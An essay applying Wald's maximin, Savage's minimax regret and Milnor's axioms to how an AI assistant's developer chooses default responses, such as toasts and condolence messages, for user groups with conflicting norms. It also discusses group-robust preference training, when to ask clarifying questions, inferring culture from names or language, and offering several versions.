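For decisions where nobody can say how likely each possible situation is, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) quotes his 1950 book, where he calls this "a reasonable solution" in such cases. Stated in gains instead of losses, the rule becomes maximin, which selects the option with the highest minimum value. The worst-case offense rule is Wald's rule with offense as the only loss.

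The statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 because it can make evidence worthless. Suppose an existing default is worth 5 points to users on average, and a new one could be worth anything from 0 to 10. One could run a trial and switch if the new default does well. In the worst case, the new default is poor and does well only by chance, so never switching would be slightly better than running the trial. Maximin therefore keeps the existing default, however large the trial.

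Minimax regret, which decision theorists credit to Savage, also counts the loss from keeping the old default when the new one is better. When a trial gives each option to the same number of people, the rule is close to picking whichever option did better.

The mathematician John Milnor compared such rules by the general principles, or axioms, that each one satisfies. The work began as *Games Against Nature* (1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and appeared in a book in 1954. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate Milnor's axioms. With norm groups in place of uncertain situations, the main ones are:

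| Axiom | Meaning for a default | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | The labels on groups and responses don't matter | Yes | Yes |
| Domination | A response that is better for every group ranks higher | Yes | Yes |
| Column duplication | Listing the same group twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | Choosing at random between two equally good responses is no worse than choosing either | Yes | Yes |
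| Row adjunction | Adding a response never changes the ranking of the others | Yes | Not if the new response is some group's clear favorite |
| Column linearity | Lowering one group's scores for every response by the same amount changes nothing | No | Yes |

No rule satisfies all six conditions. Averaging across groups with equal weights satisfies row adjunction and column linearity but fails column duplication, which is why splitting a group changed the averages for the toasts.

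Column linearity matters when one group gives everything a low score. For instance, some users dislike any personal message that a machine wrote. In an example with numbers from Puppe and Schlag, one response is worth 0 to these users and 20 to everyone else, while a second is worth 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second, which leaves the reluctant users 1 point better off and everyone else 10 points worse off. Minimax regret selects the first, because it leaves the reluctant users only 1 point worse off.

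Puppe and Schlag also show that Milnor's axioms for maximin support it less firmly than people assume. If the highest score one group could give is below the lowest score any other group could give, a rule that ignores the low-scoring group also satisfies the axioms. Minimax regret has a similar weakness, although it uses only differences within each group.

### Choosing without knowing group sizes

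A user asks for a text message declining a dinner invitation. Brisk users want it short, and formal users expect a full apology with a reason. Response P is a short apology, while Response Q is longer and gives a reason.

| Response | Value to brisk users | Value to formal users | Regret, brisk | Regret, formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Minimax regret selects Q, whose largest regret is 2. Whatever the mix of brisk and formal users, Q leaves them on average no more than 2 points below the better message for them, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

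A developer who knows the mix of users can do better, since P has the higher average value when more than two-thirds of them are brisk. Before a launch in an unfamiliar country, there may be no way to know whether brisk users exceed that share. After a year of use, the developer can find out, and then has little reason not to choose the default on that basis.

Wald and Savage had in mind one decision-maker who doesn't know which situation is real. An assistant answering a single user is in that position, because it doesn't know whether the user is brisk or formal. But when a developer sets a default for a million users, some of them will certainly get the worse outcome. Protecting the worst-off group is then more a question of fairness than of caution, and it needs a moral argument. One candidate is the egalitarian principle that society should raise the lowest level of well-being first.

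The worst-case offense rule doesn't require group sizes either, but it can select an answer that helps hardly anyone. Suppose a user asks whether to bring wine to dinner at their boss's house. "Yes, unless you know they don't drink" might be worth 8 points to everybody and cause 1 point of offense to people who dislike any recommendation of alcohol. "It depends on the host" might be worth 1 point and offend nobody. The rule selects the vague answer because its choice depends only on offense, and it would do so even if the helpful answer were worth 80 points. It selected the formal toast for the same reason, even though that toast gave half of the users very little.

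A developer can first discard any response that isn't useful enough to every group, then choose the least offensive of the rest. But to set that minimum usefulness, the developer has to decide how much usefulness to give up for less offense, and the rule had seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

### How an option that nobody chooses changes the result

Now add response R, "Can't make it," which is worth 8 to brisk users and 0 to formal ones.

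| Response | Value to brisk users | Value to formal users | Regret, brisk | Regret, formal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| R | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Minimax regret now selects P instead of Q, although R itself loses and nobody has changed their opinion of P or Q. Maximin selects Q both times.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar example and notes that no ranking from best to worst can reproduce such choices. A developer who uses minimax regret can therefore say which of P and Q is better only for a particular list of options.

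People can also manipulate the choice by adding options to the list. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one situation can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitably designed alternative. An employee who prefers P could get it by proposing a message worth 0 to formal users and anything between 7 and 11 to brisk ones.

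Defenders reply that only certain additions have this effect. According to *Maximin Safety* (2015), adding an option that is never strictly the best can't change the choice. This rules out the decoy effect, in which a shop adds a slightly worse version of a product to make the original look attractive. The bland toast template was no group's favorite, so adding it could not change the choice under minimax regret, but it did change the winner in pooled preference training. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps this weaker condition in a version of minimax regret designed so that a plan made before the evidence arrives still holds afterward.

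*Econometrics For Decision Making* reports two broader replies. The economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can judge a rule by such an axiom without considering the context of the choice. Charles Manski, also an economist, argued that breaking the axiom matters only if it does harm. When minimax regret selects a single option, no alternative is at least as good for every group and better for some.

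R also shows that brisk users could have had 8 points, so Q leaves them 5 points short rather than 2. Someone who learns that a compromise gives up more than they thought has a reason to reconsider it. This argument is convincing if the assistant could really send R, but much less so if somebody invented R's scores to change the result.

An assistant's developer can mostly avoid this problem. A language model can write almost any message, so R is available whether or not anyone lists it. The developer can estimate, for each group, the value of the best message the assistant could write if it knew the user belonged to that group, and measure all regret against these fixed benchmarks. With benchmarks of 8 and 6, P beats Q whether or not R is on the list. Adding new options can't reorder the old ones, because each response's score no longer depends on which others are listed. The developer then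 needs to check the benchmarks carefully, since inflating one gives that group more influence.

### Splitting users between two defaults

As with the warm and formal toasts, minimax regret can favor giving similar users different defaults. For example, an assistant that writes farewell cards for colleagues could default to a joking card (A), whose average value to users lies between 1 and 8, or a sincere card (B), whose average value lies between 4 and 6.

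If everyone must get the same card, choosing A could lose up to 6 − 1 = 5 points, and choosing B could lose up to 8 − 4 = 4. Minimax regret therefore selects B. If a fraction d of users gets B and the rest get A, the largest possible losses are:

- 5 × (1 − d), if B is better
- 4 × d, if A is better

The two are equal when d is 5/9. Giving five-ninths of users the sincere card cuts the largest possible loss from 4 points to 20/9, or about 2.2. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* gives Manski's general formula, where L and U are the lowest and highest possible values of each option:

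Fraction receiving B = (U_B − L_A) ÷ [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

Maximin doesn't split users. It gives everyone B, because B's lowest value of 4 is higher than A's lowest value of 1.

If the developer assigns the cards at random, splitting also lets them compare the two sets of users, see which card works better, and then move everyone to it.

The objection is that similar people get different treatment. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) distinguishes equality before the draw from equality after it. People are equal before the draw because each has the same chance of either card, but they are not equal afterward. Democratic societies usually insist on equality after the draw, though they accept some exceptions. The most notable is randomized experiments, where researchers can learn something only by treating people differently.

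An example in *Econometrics For Decision Making* shows why the stakes matter. Judges in Utah had confined 11% of a group of young male offenders, and 23% of those confined committed no new offense within two years. Among the 89% who were not confined, the figure was 41%. Nobody knows how either group would have done under the other sentence. Without assumptions about that, the share with no new offense could be up to 45 percentage points lower if everyone were confined than if nobody were, or up to 55 points higher. Manski's formula would confine about 55% of offenders, chosen at random, which limits the possible shortfall from the better policy to about 25 points, but hardly anyone would accept detention by lottery on those grounds.

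A lottery for farewell cards is far easier to accept, because the user sees the draft and can ask for another. A lottery is still a poor idea when people will compare results, as when two sisters ask the same assistant how to dress for the same funeral. The developer should also make the draw random, because assigning defaults by users' names or languages would be unequal treatment, even if the developer called it diversification.

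Splitting works less well when the developer doesn't know which group each user belongs to. In the dinner example without R, suppose the developer gives Q to a random two-thirds of users and P to the rest, instead of giving everyone Q. Brisk users' average regret falls from 2 to about 1.3, while formal users' average rises from 0 to about 1.3. The larger of the two averages is now lower, but formal users who get P have a regret of 4, whereas no one had a regret above 2 when everyone got Q.

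### One small group, or an invented one

Suppose one user in ten thousand values P at 5 points more than Q. On the original list of P and Q, this raises Q's largest regret to 5, so minimax regret selects P for everybody. Formal users, who may be a third of the population, then lose 4 points each. The result is the same if the table includes this small group but no such users exist.

A developer can guard against this by including only groups that show up in people's ratings and by setting a minimum group size in advance. Both precautions weaken the rule's protection of small groups, which is what made it attractive.

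Groups can also gain influence by overstating their reactions. If brisk users rate Q at 0 instead of 3, Q's largest regret rises to 5, and they get P. Formal users can then get Q again by rating P at −2, and so on until both sides reach the end of the scale. Under minimax regret, a group has to exaggerate the difference between responses, whereas under the worst-case offense rule it can gain influence just by reporting more offense at everything, because its scores then become the largest for every response.

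Rescaling each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 removes much of the incentive to exaggerate, but it also discards how strongly people feel. With two responses and two groups that disagree, the result is always a tie, even if one group barely cares. It may help more to ask raters what they would give up to avoid a message they dislike, such as whether they would spend two minutes rewriting it or would rather have no message at all. Developers can also track what users actually rewrite.

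### Feinberg's tests as a filter

In *Offense to Others* (1985), the philosopher Joel Feinberg asked when offense is serious enough to justify a criminal ban. His answer weighs the seriousness of the offense against the value of the conduct. Four of his tests of seriousness could help a developer decide which reactions to admit to a worst-case calculation:

| Test | Question for the developer | Example |
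|---|---|---|
| Extent | How widely would people share the reaction? | A sexual joke in a retirement speech would offend many listeners |
| Avoidability | How easily can people avoid the response? | A user can delete a draft, but mourners can't easily walk out of a eulogy |
| Consent | Did they accept the risk? | A user who requests an insulting limerick did, but the colleague it describes did not |
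| Abnormal sensitivity | Does it upset only people who are unusually easy to upset? | One reader may take any greeting except "Dear Sir" as an insult |

The tests exclude invented groups and most individual quirks. They also give more weight to speeches and sent messages, which people can't easily avoid, than to drafts. Because a default is much milder than a criminal ban, a developer can reasonably act on offense that Feinberg would have thought too slight to justify one.

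The main objection is that two of the tests reintroduce majority norms, and so can exclude the small groups the rule is meant to protect. In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia, people avoid saying the name of someone who has recently died. A condolence letter that names the dead man, as many other families expect, can cause distress there. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people make up only about 4% of Australians, so the extent test would give their reaction little weight. A developer who had never heard of the custom might also dismiss their reaction as abnormal sensitivity.

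Feinberg saw part of this danger and refused to require that offense be reasonable, because he didn't want officials ruling on which feelings are reasonable. But counting how many people share a feeling can have a similar result, since a minority's feelings count for less simply because they are uncommon.

The filter works better if the developer judges sensitivity within each group. Distress at hearing the name is normal among people who observe the custom. Avoidability and consent don't depend on how many people share a norm, so the developer can apply those tests strictly and use the other two only to exclude individual quirks. Someone still has to decide when a few similar quirks amount to a norm, and that person will probably recognize familiar customs sooner than unfamiliar ones.

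The tests can also give weight to a prejudice if enough people share it. If most mourners in a town would object to a woman giving the eulogy, their offense is widespread and hard to avoid, and they never agreed to it. The four tests alone would favor an assistant that suggests her brother speak instead. The other side of Feinberg's balance, which includes how much the speech matters to her, counts against the mourners.

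### Training a model to protect the worst-off group

Researchers have also built the worst-outcome idea into training. Usually, a reward model learns to predict which responses raters prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a single reward model predicts the choices of two groups with opposing preferences. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

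Their alternative learns a separate reward model for each group. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each step of the language model's training then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original for three pairs of opposing preferences. Each cell gives the majority's percentage first and the minority's second, although the groups were the same size in the middle column.

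| Preferences | One reward model, 10:1 data | One reward model, equal data | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
| Pair 2 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| Pair 3 | 56.0 / 45.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

Compared with training on ten-to-one data, the minority gained between 10 and 15 points and the majority lost nothing, so the average rose. Compared with the other ratios in the study, no majority lost more than about 1 point. But the new method seems to have used equal numbers from both groups, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where the minority gained between 2 and 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, a gain of 2 could easily be chance, and balanced data may explain much of the 10-to-15-point gain. GPT-4 also served as both the raters and the judge.

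Concentrating on the worst-off group can lower the average, as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) acknowledges. That paper proposes minimizing a mixture of the two:

(1 − χ) × weighted average loss + χ × largest group loss

Here χ ranges from 0, which counts only the average, to 1, which counts only the worst-off group. A developer can use the same formula to choose between finished responses, with regret as the loss. If 80% of users are brisk, P has an average regret of 0.8 and a largest regret of 4, while Q has 1.6 and 2. Q has the lower weighted loss when χ exceeds about 0.29. Choosing Q over P raises the average regret by 0.8 points and halves the largest regret.

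A more recent paper, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), trained a single model to follow weightings written into the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. It used an adversary, a procedure that keeps shifting the training toward the weightings the model currently handles worst, whereas earlier methods fixed in advance how often each weighting would appear. The table compares this method with Bone Soups, which merges separately trained models and had the best worst-case scores among the earlier methods.

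| Task | Worst score, Bone Soups | Worst score, adversary | Average, Bone Soups | Average, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful | 0.407 | 0.760 | 1.124 | 1.320 |
| Humorous and helpful | 0.665 | 1.084 | 1.232 | 1.505 |
| Good and faithful summaries | −0.184 | −0.282 | 0.645 | 0.604 |

On the two assistant tasks, results improved both for the worst-served weighting and on average. On summaries, both were slightly lower, perhaps because the two goals hardly conflict and leave little for an adversary to find. The methods differ in more than the adversary, so replacing it with a fixed mix of weightings is a better test of its effect. Lee and colleagues tried three fixed mixes and found that the adversary's advantage was modest for harmless and helpful answers but substantial for humorous and helpful ones.

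Both training methods raise the lowest score rather than reduce the largest regret. Training would therefore focus on a group that no response could please, such as the users who dislike all machine-written messages, even when the same effort might have helped others more. Lee and colleagues reduce a related problem by having the adversary use rankings within each batch, so that a goal doesn't dominate just because its numbers are larger.

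Their weightings also don't represent groups of people, and the user or developer has to specify one, so the method can't be used to decide how formal an assistant should be with someone who hasn't stated a preference. If it works as well for manners as for humor, it could still make a wrong default easier to correct, because a user who asks for more formality would be more likely to get it.

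## Asking, inferring or offering several answers instead

Each of the four rules picks one response for users who want different things. An assistant can often do better by finding out more about the user, or by letting the user choose. A developer can have it try these options in order:

1. Use what the user has already said.
2. Ask, if the answer would improve the response by more than the interruption costs.
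3. Offer several versions, if they are short and the user can choose before anything irreversible happens.
4. Act on the default and state the assumption behind it.

An assistant should first try to infer the user's norms from context, because this requires no effort from the user. Someone who has said that the reception follows a service at a mosque shouldn't have to answer a question about champagne. The context must be relevant to the request, since OpenAI tells its models not to use context merely because they have it.

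### What a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compare acting now with acting after the user has answered:

Net value of asking = expected value after the answer − expected value of acting now − cost of asking

Suppose the assistant in the worked example could find out which group the user belongs to. It would write the joking toast for group A, the warm toast for group B and the formal toast for group C, for an average of:

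0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.7

The warm toast is the best single default, averaging 6.3 points. Knowing the group would raise that average by 3.4 points, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to the user is less than that.

The warm toast's average regret is also 3.4 (0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 7). The two figures match because expected regret equals the value of perfect information, as Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) note in *Act or Clarify?* A developer who has calculated a default's average regret already knows the most that asking about the user's group could add.

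Nobody can tell an assistant that they belong to group C. A real question separates some groups and leaves others mixed:

| Question | Average value after the answer | Gain over the warm toast |
|---|---|---|
| Would the guests enjoy some teasing? | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| Should the toast honor older relatives first? | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Both of these | 9.7 | 3.4 |
| How many guests will there be? | 6.3 | 0 |

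If the user says the guests wouldn't enjoy teasing, the assistant should write the formal toast, not the warm one. Only groups B and C remain possible, and the formal toast averages 7.6 across them, against 6.6 for the warm toast. Asking about older relatives would then add another 1.8 points. If the user says teasing is fine, asking about relatives adds nothing, because only group A enjoys teasing.

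Asking how many guests there will be has no value here because the answer wouldn't change the toast. More generally, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question can't have positive value as information if the answer doesn't change what the assistant believes, what it may do, or how good its options are.

Many systems instead ask the user whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, which ignores how much a mistake would matter. Dong and colleagues compared their formula with such thresholds on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The formula matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking.

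### Why real questions are worth less

The figure of 3.4 assumes that every user gives a correct answer. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), about 100 paid participants each read a product description and answered yes-or-no questions to help a system find the product. Between 12% and 17% of their answers were wrong, and about 10% were "not sure."

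Suppose 75% of the people who want a toast identify their group correctly, 10% aren't sure, and 15% give a wrong answer, split evenly between the other two groups. Asking then raises the average by only 2.0 points, to about 8.3. People probably know their own family's manners better than they know a product description they have just read, but a best man who has never met the bride's family may do worse.

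Some users will leave instead of answering. If those who leave get nothing, asking is no longer worthwhile once more than 35% of users leave, or about 24% with the error rates above. The actual share is probably much smaller. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), a study of surveys run by an AI interviewer, recorded 88 dropouts in one group that received follow-up questions and 43 in the control group. But when it compared dropout question by question, the largest increase was only 2–3%, after the opening question.

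Repeated questions are a greater burden on users. In the product searches, participants took about seven seconds per question. When the system corrected their mistakes, they answered 11 questions per product on average, and 14% said they stopped because they were tired. When it acted on their mistakes, they answered 21, and 34% gave that reason for stopping. Wrong answers therefore mislead the system and also lead it to ask more questions.

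Saving the answer can make a minor question worth asking. Suppose knowing how the user signs off improves each email by 0.3 points, and the effort of answering the question subtracts 1 point. Asking isn't worthwhile for one email. Over 20 emails, a saved answer adds 6 points for a net gain of 5, whereas asking every time would leave the user 14 points worse off. This works for the user's own habits, but not for a fact about one set of wedding guests.

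Asking a question is also worthwhile only if it works better than letting the user correct a draft. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that compares the two options. When simulated users could easily correct an answer, the assistant often found no benefit in asking first. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions.

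For the toast, suppose that answering a question and requesting a rewrite each subtract 1 point. Asking everyone then scores 9.7 − 1 = 8.7. Writing the warm toast and waiting for corrections scores 9.0 if everyone in groups A and C requests a rewrite, since group B has nothing to correct, but about 7.7 if only half of them do. Asking is better unless nearly nine in ten dissatisfied users request a rewrite, which is unlikely given the evidence on silent dissatisfaction. Asking matters even more before an email goes to 120 guests, because nobody can correct it afterward.

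Asking users questions can make them less likely to correct the assistant's mistakes. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant that either answered directly or asked two questions first. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss a mistake on a subject the assistant had asked about. A best man who has discussed teasing with the assistant might therefore read the jokes less carefully. Developers who measure the benefit of asking by user satisfaction will overestimate that benefit.

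A model may not ask even when asking would help. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognize an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but otherwise overwhelmingly answer it directly. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general-purpose reasoning models asked for less clarification as they put more effort into reasoning. A developer who wants a model to ask clarifying questions has to build in a rule for asking them.

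### Guessing from language and names

An assistant can sometimes guess instead of asking. How sure it needs to be depends on how bad a wrong guess would be. In the worked example, the formal toast becomes better than the warm one once the chance that the user belongs to group C rises from 20% to about 34%, if A and B keep their relative sizes. The joking toast becomes the better choice only once the chance of group A reaches 71%, as calculated earlier.

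Language and names are often too weak to meet such thresholds, yet models act on them. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage," without naming a country. They gave each prompt in English and in Chinese to four American and three Chinese models, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator then labeled all 2,520 answers by the country whose legal or administrative framework they assumed. These are the combined results for the seven models:

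| Instruction to the model | English answers assuming the US | Chinese answers assuming China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 51% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25% | 45% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Telling the models to give only one answer tripled the share of English answers that assumed American rules. Without that instruction, most English answers compared several countries or stayed general. The Chinese answers assumed Chinese rules about half the time with or without the instruction. All seven models showed the same pattern, so the developer's home country doesn't explain it. However, the prompts were bare phrases, and real questions usually include more detail, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary conversations.

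A Chinese student in Germany who asks in Chinese about tenants' rights could get a fluent answer about the wrong country's law. Wang and Suresh advise asking for the location or stating the answer's scope at the beginning. If the assistant has to answer before it knows the location, they prefer that it briefly compare several countries' rules rather than give only one country's.

The same shortcut would be risky for manners because readers can't tell from a slightly too formal toast what the assistant assumed, as an attentive reader could from a reference to the wrong tax agency. In some models, manners already vary with the language of the conversation.

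Names affect responses unevenly. Pawar and colleagues took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries and put them into prompts that began "My name is," followed by questions about food, clothing, traditions or rituals. They used a model to judge whether each response leaned toward a particular culture, then compared the results with responses to the same questions without a name. Its judgments matched those of human annotators 95% of the time on a sample of 300.

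When clothing questions included a name, the average share of responses that leaned toward the name's country rose from 7.1% to 12.1%. For questions about traditions, it rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. The averages are modest because most names had little effect. But Korean and Russian names raised one Llama model's score by 40 to 50 percentage points, and Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names often made responses less specific to those countries.

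When several countries share a name, guessing a user's culture from it favors the largest or best-documented group. Jun is a name in Japan, China and the Philippines, but the models' lean was 19.5% toward Japan, 10.1% toward China and 2.8% toward the Philippines. For Mark, it was 10.1% toward the United States and 1.0% toward Canada. A Filipino user called Jun who asks what to wear to a wedding is therefore more likely to get Japanese suggestions than Filipino ones. Pawar and colleagues want models to be open about such assumptions so that users can correct them. When the assistant can ask which country the wedding is in, asking is better than guessing from the name.

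### Whether models use what they are told

Information about a user helps only if the model uses it in its answer. One cue is usually enough for a model to identify the user's country, but Miao and colleagues found that the share of answers in that country's units rose much more slowly as they added cues. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap, although smaller models still lagged.

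*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. One writes down the norms that apply to a situation, and the other uses them to answer. On *SafeWorld*, a set of culturally sensitive questions, a small model working alone mentioned a relevant norm in 52.4% of its answers. With norms from a larger model trained to write them, it did so in 76.8%. The figure was 72.7% when the larger model had not been trained for this, so much of the gain came from writing the norms separately or from the larger model's knowledge. The extra step can also make results worse. On another benchmark, the untrained norm writer lowered the figure from 81.3% to 67.7%, and the trained one only brought it back to 81.6%.

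Even when a user states a norm directly, the response may not follow it. *The Culture Within* tested three openly available models on 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the question is what the host should do. In Indonesia, hosts generally set the gift aside to open later. When no country was named, the models' answers fitted English-speaking countries best.

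In situations from other countries where the true norm contradicted the model's usual answer, models followed the norm in 61–67% of cases when the prompt stated only the norm, and in 88–92% when it also named the country. Someone who writes "we don't open gifts in front of guests" may therefore get a less suitable answer than someone who adds "in Indonesia." The prompts stated norms as facts, not as requests, so a direct instruction such as "have the host put the gift away" might work better.

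The models also followed false norms too often. When the prompt named the country but stated the opposite of its real custom, only 16–43% of answers matched the real custom. In a smaller test, attributing the false norm to a guide to local customs lowered the figure to 5–7.5%. Adding that the user doubted the norm raised it to 43–91%. After further training, the models rejected false norms in at least 85% of cases but followed true norms 5–7 percentage points less often. They might also reject a real custom that a user describes from their own community.

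An assistant can avoid some of this trade-off by considering where a description of norms comes from. It should normally follow a user's description of how their own family behaves, because users are seldom wrong about that, but be more skeptical of a web page about a whole country.

Other users want to depart from a norm. Borah and colleagues' PACT benchmark sets a country's norm against a personal preference. In one scenario, a guest in India would rather start eating while the food is hot than wait for the host. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the personal preference most often. Mistral-7B almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it.

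The country shifted these choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Models allowed more personal preference in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Some of that difference may be sensible, because societies vary in how strictly they enforce norms. The difference is harder to defend when everyone involved agrees to depart from the norm.

Models also followed preferences about identity, taste or health more readily than those about habit or convenience, so users may need a serious reason to get what they ask for. A developer can check for this by sending a model the same preference with and without a reason, and with several different countries, then comparing the replies.

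### Offering several versions

In 2018 Google Translate began translating the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor." The Turkish pronoun doesn't indicate gender, and the system had previously given only the masculine version. The second translation adds four words, and the user doesn't have to explain anything.

People make a similar choice in conversation. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 125 people how they would answer questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When participants couldn't tell what the customer wanted, they more often listed every drink if there were four, and more often asked a question if there were eight.

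Offering several answers can also be more accurate than asking. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a model trained to list the possible meanings of a question and answer each one. On ambiguous questions about a text, it did better than every system tested that asked what the user meant before answering. Those answers were short, though, so the result may not apply to longer writing such as a toast.

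The best pair of versions need not include the best single default:

| Toasts offered | Average value if users pick their favorite |
|---|---|
| Warm only | 6.3 |
| Warm and formal | 7.7 |
| Joking and warm | 8.3 |
| Joking and formal | 8.8 |
| All three | 9.7 |

The joking and formal toasts make the best pair because different groups like them best, and group B finds the formal one acceptable. If we subtract 1 point for each extra version the user has to read, the pair scores 7.8 and all three score 7.7, so the third toast isn't quite worth including. These scores assume that a draft the user rejects does no harm, which is reasonable for most jokes but not for a version that insults the user's faith.

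The main drawback of offering several versions is length. A two-minute toast is roughly 250 words, so three versions make a long reply, especially on a phone or through a screen reader. Each yes-or-no choice doubles the number of versions, so covering every combination of teasing, alcohol and a blessing would take eight toasts. The assistant can avoid most of this by writing one toast and adding an optional closing line with a blessing.

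Offering several versions doesn't help when the assistant can take an action only once. It can draft two invitations but send only one to the 120 guests, and it can't book both a steakhouse and a vegetarian restaurant for the same dinner. If it can't wait for the user to choose, as with the condolence letter to Leila, it has to make the choice itself.

### Stating the assumption

When asking would burden the user too much and offering several versions would take too much space, the assistant uses its default. It can then add a sentence such as "I've kept this informal and left out alcohol; tell me if you'd like to thank the grandparents first." The user can read this in a few seconds and learn of a change they might not have thought to request.

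When an assistant states an assumption, it should describe the response, not the user. "I've suggested a kimono because your name is Jun" reveals a guess about the user's ancestry, which may be wrong and may be unwelcome even if it is right. "I've assumed the wedding is in Japan" is easier to correct. For legal questions, the assistant should state the assumption at the beginning, as Wang and Suresh recommend, because a user may act on the first few lines.

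A stated assumption protects only people who read it and know whether it is true.

### Who loses when an assistant asks

Asking about teasing and older relatives helps groups A and C in the worked example but not group B, which would have received its favorite toast anyway. Answering wastes the time of group B's members, though this is a small loss if the questions take a few seconds.

The loss is larger for people who find a question painful or risky to answer. Suppose being asked takes 1 point from most users but 8 from each person in group C. The average loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, which is still less than 3.4, so asking seems worthwhile. But each person in group C ends up with 10 − 8 = 2 points, when the warm toast would have given them 3. A developer should therefore compare the loss and benefit within each group as well as on average.

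If an assistant asks about alcohol only when the user has an Arabic name, a user called Mohammed has to explain himself in every conversation, while a user called Mark never does. Asking everyone, or saving the answer with the user's permission, would be fairer.

For others, an honest answer could be dangerous. An employee in recovery may not want to say so on an account that the employer can read. A gay man may live where homosexuality is punished by law, and a woman who has left her family's religion may share a device with her parents. Saving the answer helps people who are tired of repeating themselves, but it increases the danger for these users.

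The assistant can reduce the risk by asking about the response instead of the person. For writing a toast, "Shall I leave out alcohol?" is as useful as "Are you Muslim?", and people can say yes to the first question for many reasons. The user should also be able to skip the question and still get a good default. Models were found to follow a norm more reliably when told the country, so users who keep their background private may get worse answers. Developers can test for this by checking whether "no alcohol, please" works equally well with and without an explanation.

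Asking also fails people who don't know the answer. A recent immigrant who uses the assistant to learn what wedding guests expect can't tell it whether the guests want jokes. Wang and Suresh raise a similar concern about newcomers who don't yet know the names of the institutions an assistant asks about. Users are more likely to give a usable answer about facts they can observe, such as where the wedding is or whether the grandparents will attend, than about what is customary.
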